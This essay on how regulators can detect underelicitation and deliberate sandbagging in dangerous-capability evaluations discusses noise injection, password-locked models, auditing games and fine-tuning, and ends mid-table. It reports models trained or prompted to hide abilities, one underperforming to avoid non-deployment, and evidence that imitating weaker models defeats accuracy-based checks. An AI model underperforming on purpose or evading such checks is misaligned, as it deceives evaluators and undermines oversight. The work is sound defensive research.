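MMLU-Pro ≈ 44.0 + 0.416 × MATH-level-5

The models typically lie about 8 points from this line. The formula predicts 74.5% on MMLU-Pro for Llama-2-7B, so its actual score is about 66 points too low. The same formula gives these results for other models:

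| Case | MATH-level-5 | Predicted MMLU-Pro | Actual or assumed MMLU-Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.3 | 74.5 | 8.3 | −66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.5 | 55.0 | 49.9 | −5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, if it lost 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro | 61.4 | 69.6 | 64.9 | −4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6 | 67.6 | 77.5 | +9.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if it lost 8 points on every test | 48.6 | 64.2 | 69.5 | +5.3 |

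The anomaly in Llama-2-7B's row doesn't show which score is wrong. The mathematics score is at least as suspicious, since a small model from 2023 should not match o1-preview. The GPQA-diamond score of 39.3% also looks odd, because it is identical to the larger Llama-2-13B's score and to the average of the other 31 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated missing entries without marking them in the table, and these two GPQA-diamond scores are probably among them.

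The check also can't show whether a low score was intentional. The researchers collected the scores themselves and had no reason to make Llama-2-7B look bad. Llama-2-13B scored zero on the other three tests, which suggests that the software had trouble with this family of models. Llama-2-13B and QwQ-32B-Preview also fall more than 40 points below the line, so the check would flag three of the 33 models in the table, although nobody was trying to deceive. Regulators should examine a flagged model's test records before accusing anyone.

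Smaller losses are harder to find. A 3.5-point loss would take Gemini 1.5 Flash below the study's first cut-off but leave it less than 5 points under the line, well within the normal spread. A regulator that investigated every difference of that size would spend most of its time on honest providers.

The check fails almost completely when every score falls together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally does better on MMLU-Pro than its mathematics score predicts, so an eight-point loss on every test brings its MMLU-Pro score closer to the prediction and makes the model look more ordinary. This can happen by accident. The token limit lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores on both tests, so the comparison between them looks normal.

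Deliberate concealment has defeated this kind of check. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes an experiment in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Checks based on accuracy failed because the altered models imitated the score profiles of weaker ones. *What Lies Beyond Perception* proves mathematically that if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, an evaluator who sees only the model's behaviour cannot tell the two apart.

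This result covers a model that keeps up the imitation however the evaluator tests it. It is less discouraging for detecting underelicitation, because an unaltered model in a weak harness isn't imitating anything.

### What customers and employees can reveal

After release, a regulator can compare the test with the product. If the provider sells an agent that works for hours and summarises its own history, it needs to explain why its test stopped after a few minutes and discarded the history. The regulator can also buy ordinary access and run its own questions, as Bowen and colleagues did in their chemistry experiment. Any scores OpenAI reported would have had to be at least as high as those they got from the public version of o1. But this evidence comes only after the model is in use, and it reveals little about abilities that the product's safeguards block.

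Employees may know why the company chose a weak test procedure, which can't be learned by comparing scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues mention whistleblowers as one way to discover that a provider trained its model on test questions, whether to raise or lower its score. An employee could also report that a manager rejected a better scaffold because it raised the score.

Company protections for such reports vary widely. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, 90% on this criterion. Under the Anthropic framework they rated, staff could report breaches anonymously, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation and not to impose contract terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Whistleblowers are most useful when somebody decided to weaken the tests, because in a case of motivated neglect, employees may know only that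 the testing ended early.

### Adding noise to the weights

A different kind of test looks for ability that someone has deliberately suppressed in a model. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that adds small random numbers to a model's weights, the learned values that determine its behaviour. This noise should lower the score of a model with no suppressed ability. If an ability has been suppressed, the noise may disrupt the suppression before it destroys the ability, and the score will temporarily rise.

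They tried 100 levels of noise, each with five different sets of random numbers, and recorded the best score. Dividing it by the score without noise gives the improvement ratio

φ = best score with noise / score without noise

For an honest model, the ratio φ should stay close to 1. Tice and colleagues ran 24 comparisons on eight models. In some, the prompt told the model to answer badly, and in others the model had been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. φ was between 1.00 and 1.14 for the honest versions and between 1.18 and 10.3 for the underperforming ones. A simple classifier using only φ was right 96% of the time on models that were new to it.

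In the most realistic case, Mistral Large was told to do its best but found a note in its files saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. Its score fell, and adding noise then raised it by half. When the note instead warned against doing badly, adding noise raised the score by only 7.5%. Tice and colleagues made this comparison only once.

Noise can produce a high ratio without uncovering any knowledge. A model that avoids the right answers might score 5% on a test with four options. If noise only scrambled its answers, the score would rise to about 25% and φ would be 5. The regulator should therefore look at the score the model reaches as well as the ratio. Mistral Large's result is less likely to have this problem, because its mathematics questions had no options to guess from.

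The method did less well in a harder trial, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team trained models to underperform and another team tried to identify them. Noise sometimes raised these models' scores, but much less than it had raised the scores of models simply told to do badly, which typically doubled. The researchers judged the method unreliable and found that it couldn't distinguish deliberate underperformance from innocent underelicitation.

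Cost is a further obstacle. Testing five sets of random numbers at 100 noise levels takes 500 runs of the benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating $1,000 a run as a sign that a benchmark is too expensive. At that price, the full procedure would cost $500,000. A regulator could try fewer noise levels but might miss the one that works. It would also need the provider's permission to alter the model's weights, but would not need to read them.

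If a model's score rises when noise is added, the regulator has good reason to think that the model can do better than its reported score. A score that doesn't rise proves very little, particularly for an unaltered model in a weak harness, which has no hidden restraint for the noise to disrupt. In either case, the regulator needs a stronger way to test the model to learn how much better it can do.

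## How evaluators elicit more from the same model

An evaluator who suspects that a score is too low can start with techniques any customer can use, such as rewriting the prompt. For other techniques, the evaluator needs a special version of the model, and for the most powerful ones, permission to train it. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

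### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Improving the prompt requires the least access to the model and doesn't change the model itself. The evaluator might ask the model to reason step by step, ask it to divide a task into parts, or show it a few worked examples. But the prompt mustn't supply the ability under test. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give the example of translating single words from French. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

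Nobody knows in advance which prompt will help. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, auditors had to work out which models a rival team had trained to underperform. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, some of them unrelated to the tasks, such as Bible verses. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models, and one model with a hidden ability gained less from prompting than two ordinary models did. Each model responded to different prompts, and the auditors struggled to run every combination often enough to rule out chance. Trying 17 prompts on ten tests, three times each, takes 510 runs per model.

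The unexpected gains complicated the auditors' work because they were trying to identify which models were deliberately underperforming. A regulator that only wants a better estimate of capability can accept any real gain, whatever its cause. But it can't conclude much when prompting fails to produce one.

Using better tools and scaffolds requires no more access to the model than prompting does, but someone has to write and debug the software, and it helps only if it suits the model. The institute also lists setups in which several copies of a model criticise each other's work.

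Larger budgets use computing time instead of staff time. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) explains why repeated attempts can bring out an ability that a single attempt misses. Some behaviours are rare but turn up if the evaluator samples enough answers. Others lie behind a "barrier" of several unlikely steps, which makes plain repetition impractical. If a solution needs five unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of 10%, about one attempt in 100,000 will succeed. But an evaluator who can recognise each correct step and let the model retry from there needs about 50 tries in total.

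When a model gets several attempts, someone also has to choose the best one. In the earlier example, a model succeeds 5% of the time and gets 50 attempts. With a perfect checker, it scores 92%. If the checker picks a correct attempt in only 60% of the cases where one exists, the score is 55%. Picking at random gives 5%. The evaluator should use only a checker that a real user could have, because one that uses the answer key does part of the task for the model.

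### Versions that don't refuse

A company can make a helpful-only version of its model by training it on examples of complying with requests, and this usually takes few examples. The new version scores higher if refusals lowered the original model's score.

Training a model not to refuse does not help if the model tries to answer and does badly. In the auditing game, this kind of training cut refusals almost to zero, but no model's test performance improved, and scores on most tasks fell considerably. Earlier researchers had more success with models that hid an ability, often using training examples much closer to the test tasks. A regulator that receives a version without refusals should therefore also test it on harmless tasks. If it does worse on them than the public version, the training has probably damaged it, and its score on the dangerous tasks will be too low as well.

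### Training the model on the task

Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a task with a good answer, and the training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives similar answers. The evaluator needs these demonstrations and some computing power, but not necessarily a copy of the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI and others already offer services that let customers fine-tune a model without access to its weights.

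Good demonstrations are expensive because people usually have to write them. They may also teach the model the wrong approach, since a model that works differently from people might do worse after learning to copy them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes, for example, that AI agents working on a set of research engineering problems checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. People also cannot write demonstrations for tasks beyond human ability.

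Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model attempts the task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes more computing power, because the model has to keep producing new attempts during training, and it requires a grader that can tell good work from bad.

Li and Liu's analysis helps to show where it fails. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Let p be the probability of an answer before training, q its probability afterwards, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty. For a good answer a and a bad answer b, ideal training gives

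log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

Suppose the model gives the good answer once in 1,000 attempts and the bad one otherwise. The reward term has to exceed 6.9 before the good answer becomes more likely than the bad one. If the model gives the good answer once in a million attempts, the term has to exceed 13.8, only twice as much. In theory, then, even a very rare ability isn't much harder to bring out.

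But real training can reinforce only the answers that the model produces. In a round of 640 attempts, the first model has a 47% chance of giving at least one good answer, and the second has a 0.06% chance. The second model will probably go through many rounds without a success to reinforce. Redwood Research suggests that a person could then propose a strategy and tell the model to try it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) confirms that reinforcement learning can fail to bring out an ability that training on demonstrations quickly recovers.

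### Developing on one set of tasks and reporting on another

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a procedure to raise the score may end up with a score that is too high. The AI Security Institute has a checklist to guard against this. Its staff establish a baseline, run a pilot study and decide what kind of analysis to do. They look for "egregious failures" and fix them, try the prompting techniques that could plausibly help, and keep information from the test out of the development work. They also report attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

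An evaluator can divide the tasks into a development set and a held-out set. The evaluator starts with a simple procedure on the development tasks, reads the records of the failed runs, fixes what can be fixed, and runs the tasks again, repeating this until further changes stop helping. The evaluator then makes no more changes to the procedure and uses its score on the held-out tasks as the result.

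Reading the records is slow, but it helps the evaluator decide which failures to work on. Some failures have nothing to do with ability. For instance, the software may have cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may have submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. Fixing such problems helps on nearly every task. If the model misunderstands a technical concept, the evaluator can try better prompts or training, but the model may well lack the ability. Other changes help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, telling a model to check every step prevents mistakes on short tasks but can exhaust the budget on long ones.

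Server crashes and similar faults can still occur during the held-out test. The evaluator can fix them and repeat the run if the rule for repeating runs was set beforehand and doesn't depend on whether the evaluator likes the result.

Tuning on the test tasks overstates capability even if nobody cheats. For example, an agent might have an even chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and an evaluator might try 20 versions of the scaffold that don't change those odds. The scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the agent's ability by about 13 points.

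Running the winning version again would remove this error, but not the effect of hints that apply only to those tasks, such as a line in the prompt about a particular file that the model kept overlooking. In an extreme case from the auditing game, training on the record of one won game of tic-tac-toe raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. Their opponent always replied in the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves from that record. Most of the gain would presumably disappear against a less predictable opponent.

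Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise. With 25 tasks instead of 50, the standard error of a score near 50% rises from 7 points to 10. If a public benchmark contains similar tasks, the evaluator can develop elicitation methods on it and save the whole official test for the end.

### Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

It's hard to say how well any of these techniques works, because nobody knows the true capability of an ordinary model. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues got around this with "password-locked" models, which they trained to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to match the model's score with the password without using the password.

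Their main experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and four kinds of task:

| Task | Problems | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Close to full recovery from very few demonstrations |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Close to full recovery from very few demonstrations |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Quick improvement, but a large gap remained |
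| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Close to full recovery, but most of it took a few hundred demonstrations |

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions need more demonstrations because an example with a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. The gap on explaining errors seems to come from the demonstrations, because the researchers got very close to the known level on every task when they used the strong model's own answers.

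Poor demonstrations limit how much capability fine-tuning can recover. When researchers trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models became better than Llama-7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, however many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from some real evaluations, such as those in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

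Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain errors, but did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When the locked model gave random output, reinforcement learning recovered none of the hidden ability because it had nothing to reinforce.

These models were fairly easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to represent a developer who works hard to hide an ability, and they warn that an ability hidden by a password may be easier to elicit than one that a model has never had reason to show. In a small side experiment, models that had the lock from the beginning of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

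Jang and colleagues summarise a 2025 comparison by Hofstätter and colleagues, who tried worked examples, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning on password-locked models. Methods that involved fine-tuning generally did best.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and gave the auditors an opponent. The final game had five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. With 160 hours of staff time and no permission to train the models, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, with permission to fine-tune, they classified two correctly.

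Fine-tuning worked better than that result suggests. Training on one correct demonstration of a task from a stronger model restored both underperforming models' full performance on that task. The auditors misjudged one of them, Oak, because it underperformed only on a cybersecurity test that required tools, and they ran out of time to set up training for such tasks. The researchers later found that a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points. Ordinary models sometimes gained too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions, which made the auditors wrongly suspect one of them.

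The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether training on one subject brings out ability in another. In 2024, demonstrations from one area of mathematics recovered performance in all areas. In the auditing game, a demonstration from a set of reasoning problems improved Oak's performance on those problems but didn't improve its cybersecurity score. This is probably because Oak wasn't underperforming on the reasoning problems, so training on them didn't teach it to stop underperforming. Greenblatt and colleagues also had little success with demonstrations from subjects they hadn't locked.

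A regulator should therefore use demonstrations of the kind of task it is worried about. These may be hard to obtain for dangerous abilities, and the regulator can't assume that harmless substitutes will work.

### Revealing an ability or teaching a new one

If a model scores 30% in its provider's test and 70% after the regulator fine-tunes it, the provider may object that the regulator taught it the skill, and that could be right. Oak's password raised its cybersecurity score by only 13 points, compared with about 35 for the single demonstration. Either the password didn't bring out everything the model could do, or the training added something. Part of the gain may also have been luck, because the auditors kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself.

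Under Li and Liu's proposed definition, training elicits an ability if it makes the model do more reliably what it could already do within a realistic budget of attempts and search. Training creates an ability if it lets the model do something it couldn't do before within that budget. The distinction depends on the budget, just as capability depends on which procedures count as feasible. For example, an answer that appears once in a million attempts is out of reach for a tester who can make only a thousand.

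A more practical test is how much training the model needs, since a model that already has the skill should need little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions, recovered 95%.

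Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the amount in bits. A model's loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer, so guessing among four options costs 2 bits. As training goes through the examples for the first time, they record the loss on each one just before the model learns from it. They subtract the loss that the finished model has on new examples, and add up the differences:

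EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much useful information a model took from the training data. Suppose two models start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per example, and finish at 0.5 bits. One gets there after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. The other improves steadily over 5,000 examples, averaging 0.75 bits above its final loss, so its EDL is 3,750 bits. The models have the same starting and final scores as each other, but the first almost certainly had the skill already.

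*Bits That Count* reports experiments with several families of models in which eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a similar level, and one example was sometimes enough. But a quick gain doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues show that a model can improve rapidly at first just by learning the expected answer format, and that a single example can teach it a lot if the example reveals a simple rule.

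Kane and colleagues use a related idea to find hidden tendencies. They fine-tune a model while allowing only a random fraction of the trainable parameters to change. One of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this. With 5% of the parameters free to change, training on examples of the behaviour had 64% of the effect of training without the restriction. For two other behaviours that the search had never found, the figure was zero. The difference between the behaviours disappeared when all the parameters could change, and the model learned nothing when too few could.

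That result concerns how readily a model does something it is known to be capable of, so it doesn't apply directly to skills. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. Still, a regulator could borrow the design by fine-tuning the model with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, and doing the same with a weaker model that almost certainly lacks the skill. If one demonstration raises the suspect model's score from 30% to 70% but leaves the weaker model's score unchanged, the provider will have trouble arguing that the regulator taught the model the skill. If both models improve slowly together, that argument is plausible.

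The distinction matters less than it might seem for judging risk, because someone who wants to misuse a model cares only about how much work it takes to get the skill, whether or not the model already had it. The regulator can cover both cases by reporting the number of demonstrations and the amount of computing used next to the score.

### When to stop

An evaluator can always try another prompt or scaffold. A plateau in the score reflects only the techniques tried so far, so it is not enough reason to stop. In the auditing game, extensive prompting barely helped with one model, but a single demonstration then brought out its full performance. An evaluator learns more from quickly trying every kind of technique than from perfecting one.

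Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, considers elicitation good enough when it serves the purpose of the test, which is to support an upper limit on what the model will do in use. This standard means different things for two sources of danger.

For human misuse, Redwood Research asks, much as Barnett and Thiergart did, whether the testers have more labour and skill than the likely misusers. It imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who would probably be fewer and less skilled. The evaluator repeats the test as better techniques appear, but this works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once anyone can download the model, the testers would have to match every technique that researchers anywhere will ever think of.

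If a model might hold back during testing and then do better in use, the evaluator has to do more than hire extra testers: they have to list the ways the model might underperform and explain why each has been removed or is unlikely. General compliance training should remove habits that appear across all tasks, such as reluctance to do harm, but it may not fix a model that holds back on only a few important ones. To fix that, the evaluator needs training tasks on which the model would also hold back, a training signal that penalises it for doing so, and evidence that the training worked.

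This gets difficult when there are few tasks. A Redwood Research essay gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If collusion with other AI systems ends up in the test half and the model does badly at it, the model may be unable to collude, or it may be holding back on that task alone. The essay's author thought models at the time weren't capable of such targeted behaviour. That judgement is now out of date, because *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* lists evidence that leading models already have many of the abilities this behaviour would require.

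A small regulator might have four evaluators and 240 hours for each model, which is what the auditors had for the five models in the final game. Split evenly across the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, that is 60 hours per risk. Redwood Research's 100 contractors, working at the same time, would put in that many hours in under an hour.

The regulator can still meet the standard for human misuse if it limits which misusers its claim covers. Four specialists with permission to fine-tune and a version of the model that doesn't refuse may well get more out of it than a lone amateur using the public product. They can't claim to have got more out of it than a criminal organisation or a state could, and their report should say so. For most tasks, 60 hours is too short to meet the standard for a model that holds back, but the regulator could fine-tune on a few demonstrations for the one or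 two abilities that worry it most.

Another standard is to match the effort of a motivated bad actor. Google DeepMind's staff had doubts about whether their company's testing did so, and a small regulator certainly can't put in as many hours as an attacker who can spend a year on one goal. But access can make up for a lot of effort, as the single demonstration did in the auditing game, and the regulator may be able to get access that the attacker lacks.

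A safety margin like the one in the Code of Practice takes the least work. It has to allow for techniques that the testers missed and for techniques invented later. The AI Security Institute's figure, an improvement worth five to twenty times the training compute, gives a rough idea of how large the margin should be. Suppose the combined score in the European proposal rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in training compute. The improvement would then add 0.7 to 1.3 to the score. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.79 above the threshold. A regulator that has already used good prompts and scaffolds has captured part of this gain and can choose a smaller margin.

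A regulator could also measure the margin by testing a year-old model with both last year's procedure and the current one. The difference between the results is one year's improvement in elicitation. This takes at most two rounds of testing and, if the model is still on sale, doesn't require the provider's cooperation. But any margin also catches models that really are below the threshold, so a regulator that relies on a wide margin to save work shifts the burden to honest providers.

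A regulator can make a small budget go further by testing models lightly until they come near the threshold, as the companies do. The LessWrong post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* also accepts this approach. The regulator could give most models a day of testing with an established scaffold and save its hours for those near the threshold.

How long the regulator needs to search also depends on what it wants to show. Suppose the provider reports a score of 40% and the threshold is 50%. If the model scores 65% on enough held-out tasks under one valid procedure, the regulator has shown that the model exceeds the threshold and can stop there, even if a better procedure exists. It has to keep searching only if it wants to confirm that a low score is right.

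## The rule that the regulator's higher result takes precedence

Hobbhahn and colleagues give a rule for deciding which score counts when a provider and a regulator get different results from the same model, such as the provider's 40% and the regulator's 65% in the last example. The regulator's result takes precedence if the regulator can get "substantially better performance" out of the model "with the same methods the model provider has claimed they were using".

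The proposal doesn't put a number on "substantially", set a penalty or describe an appeals process. How well the rule works depends on how a regulator settles these points.

### Why the rule runs one way

Each valid score is a lower bound on capability. The provider has shown that the model can do at least 40% of the tasks, and the regulator has shown that it can do at least 65%. Both claims are true, and together they put capability at 65% or more:

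C(m, E) ≥ max [P(m, e₁), P(m, e₂)]

If the scores were reversed, with 65% from the provider and 40% from the regulator, the regulator's result would add nothing, because a model that can do at least 65% of the tasks can also do at least 40%.

A much lower result can still cast doubt on the higher one, for instance if the lower one came from hidden questions of equal difficulty. A provider that advertised the 65% and now wants to stay below the threshold might make this argument. It would need evidence of contamination, because a second low score could come from a weak test.

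Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) build the same reasoning into a mathematical model in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They estimate how dangerous an AI system is by the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the set of tests has the same sensitivity, r, at every level, the chance that the estimate falls short of the true level by more than s is e^(−rs), and the average shortfall is 1/r.

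If two teams test independently and the higher result counts, their combined sensitivity is therefore the sum of their individual sensitivities. Suppose the provider's tests fall short by 10 points on average (sensitivity r = 0.1) and the regulator's by 20 (r = 0.05). The higher result then falls short by an average of 1/(0.1 + 0.05), or about 6.7 points. So the regulator improves the estimate even when it is clearly worse at testing than the provider.

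In this model, tests never overstate what a system can do. Real scores can also be too high by chance, so a regulator can't act on every small difference.

### Three versions of the rule

Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule covers only results that the regulator obtains with the provider's declared method. A broader rule would let the regulator use any stronger method that counts as feasible. The broadest rule would accept the highest valid result from anyone, including universities, customers and competitors. In the table, the provider reports 40% unless stated otherwise, and the entries show which score counts.

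| What happens | Same declared method | Any feasible method | Highest valid result from anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator repeats the declared method and gets 41% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The regulator repeats the declared method and gets 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| The declared method gives 41%, but a better scaffold gives 65% | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| The regulator finds nothing better, but a university gets a valid 65% | 40% | 40%, unless the regulator repeats the university's test | 65% |
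| The provider reports 65% and the regulator gets 40% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| The regulator gets 65% with a scaffold that contains the answers | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Under the same-method rule, the regulator tests the provider's report. This catches a company that claims to have worked harder than it did, or that ran a good procedure carelessly. But a company that chooses a weak harness and describes it honestly would not be caught, as the third row shows. A rule that allows any feasible method covers that case too, because the regulator tests the model itself.

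The narrow rule makes more sense for the question-and-answer benchmarks, where the regulator sets the procedure and a provider can't declare a weak one. It gives the least protection on agent tests, where underelicitation is easiest.

The regulator's choice of test settings also depends on how precisely the provider describes its method. If the provider declares one scaffold, 2 million tokens and a single attempt, the regulator has to use those settings. If it claims only to have used "state-of-the-art scaffolding", the regulator can reasonably try any scaffold that fits the description. A provider that wants to limit the regulator's options therefore has a reason to be precise.

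Even a well-meaning provider may find it hard to describe a test well enough for others to repeat it. In early 2026, NIST, the US government's standards agency, was still seeking comments on draft guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for making evaluations reproducible as "only beginning to emerge".

One reason to accept results from anyone is that outsiders may know something the regulator doesn't. Riegler and colleagues note that a third party can exceed a provider's score with a better harness, more computing power or different intuitions about the model's strengths. But a competitor has a motive to inflate the score, and an outsider's test may contain leaked answers. The regulator should therefore repeat an outsider's test before acting on the result. Once it has done so, the result also counts under the rule that allows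 any feasible method.

For agent tests, I would expect the middle rule to work best, provided that outsiders have an easy way to send in their methods.

### How large "substantially" has to be

Two runs of the same model will differ a little by chance, so the regulator has to know how large a difference chance can produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a score s on n tasks, and for the difference between two independent scores, the standard errors are

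SE(s) = √[s(1 − s)/n]

SE(difference) = √[SE₁² + SE₂²]

A difference is distinguishable from chance at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error. Near 50% success, two scores on 50 tasks must therefore be about 20 points apart, while on 500 tasks about 6 points is enough. The last column shows how often the regulator would detect a real elicitation gap of 10 points:

| Tasks | Standard error of one score | Difference needed | Chance of detecting a 10-point gap |
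|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 20 | 17% |
| 198 | 3.6 | 10 | 51% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6 | 89% |

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified that cuts the cost of a run by about 90%. But on that version, a provider could underelicit its model by 10 points and escape detection five times out of six.

These margins may be too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The usual formula fails when a model solves nothing, because it then gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to 7% for a model that fails all 50 tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing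 that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. Correcting for that would make the margins about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

#### Comparing results task by task

The 20-point margin is calculated as if each run had used its own random set of tasks. If both runs used the same 50 tasks, the regulator can estimate the difference between them more precisely by pairing the results for each task.

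Suppose the provider's run solved 20 tasks and the regulator's solved 29. The difference is 18 points, just short of the margin. Suppose also that 19 tasks were solved in both runs, one only in the provider's and ten only in the regulator's. If the two procedures were equally good, each of the 11 tasks on which they disagree would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The regulator therefore has good evidence that its procedure is better.

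The same totals could also occur with only 11 solved tasks in common, nine solved only by the provider and 18 solved only by the regulator. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the evidence would be much weaker. The regulator therefore needs the provider's result on every task as well as the total.

On HumanEval's 164 problems, with one answer per problem and no pairing, two models' scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to 2–4. Wang compares different models, whereas the regulator compares a model with itself, so the two sets of results should agree more closely and pairing should help at least as much.

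NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The regulator has to allow only for chance variation between runs when deciding whether it got more out of the model on these 50 tasks, but it also has to allow for the choice of tasks when deciding how good the model is at such work in general.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a setup's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5. At that level of variation, two single runs on the same 500 tasks would have to differ by about 4 points before chance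 became an unlikely explanation. With 50 tasks, they would have to differ by about 13 points, if variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, as it usually does.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model's choices predictable, did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

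If the regulator and the provider each run the 50 tasks ten times, the margin falls from 13 points to about 4. But each has then made 500 attempts, so using a small test no longer saves anything. If the provider supplies only one run, ten runs by the regulator reduce the margin only to about 10 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical levels of variation, two runs per side on the full set of 500 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference, and nine are enough to detect a 2-point difference. A regulator could reasonably define "substantially" as 5 points on the full test and ask for two runs per side. These figures come from coding tasks and three openly available models, so the regulator should measure the variation again for other tests.

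#### The best of many runs

If the regulator tries many procedures and keeps the highest score, that score may be high partly by luck, which raises the risk of a false alarm. With 50 tasks and 20 procedures, none of them really better than the provider's, the best still has about a 21% chance of beating the provider's score by the 20-point margin, compared with 2.5% for a single procedure.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, shows how a best run can mislead. A Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best runs on one task, but Qwen's results varied so much that its best was not reproducible. A new run on held-out tasks would guard against mistaking a result like Qwen's for one the model can repeat.

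#### Comparing the score with the threshold

A clear difference between two scores may have no legal effect. Suppose the threshold is 50%. If the provider reports 10% and the regulator gets 35%, the provider's testing looks poor, but the model is still below the threshold. A trivial difference can change the model's class, as when the provider reports 49% and the regulator gets 52%.

To classify the model, the regulator can compare its own score directly with the threshold. The threshold is fixed, so only the regulator's score is subject to chance and the required margin is smaller, about 14 points above the threshold on 50 tasks and about 4 on 500. Comparing the regulator's score with the provider's is more useful for deciding whether the provider tested properly.

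### Why replacement alone does not deter

If the regulator only replaces a low score with its own higher one, a provider that gets caught has the same duties it would have had after an honest test, while a provider that doesn't get caught avoids them.

Let B be what the provider gains by staying below the threshold, after subtracting any sales it loses because of the low score. Let q be the probability of detection and F the penalty. Compared with honest testing, underelicitation pays on average when

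(1 − q)B > qF

With F at zero, it pays for any q below 1. To deter it, F has to be at least B(1 − q)/q:

| Probability of detection | Smallest deterrent penalty |
|---|---|
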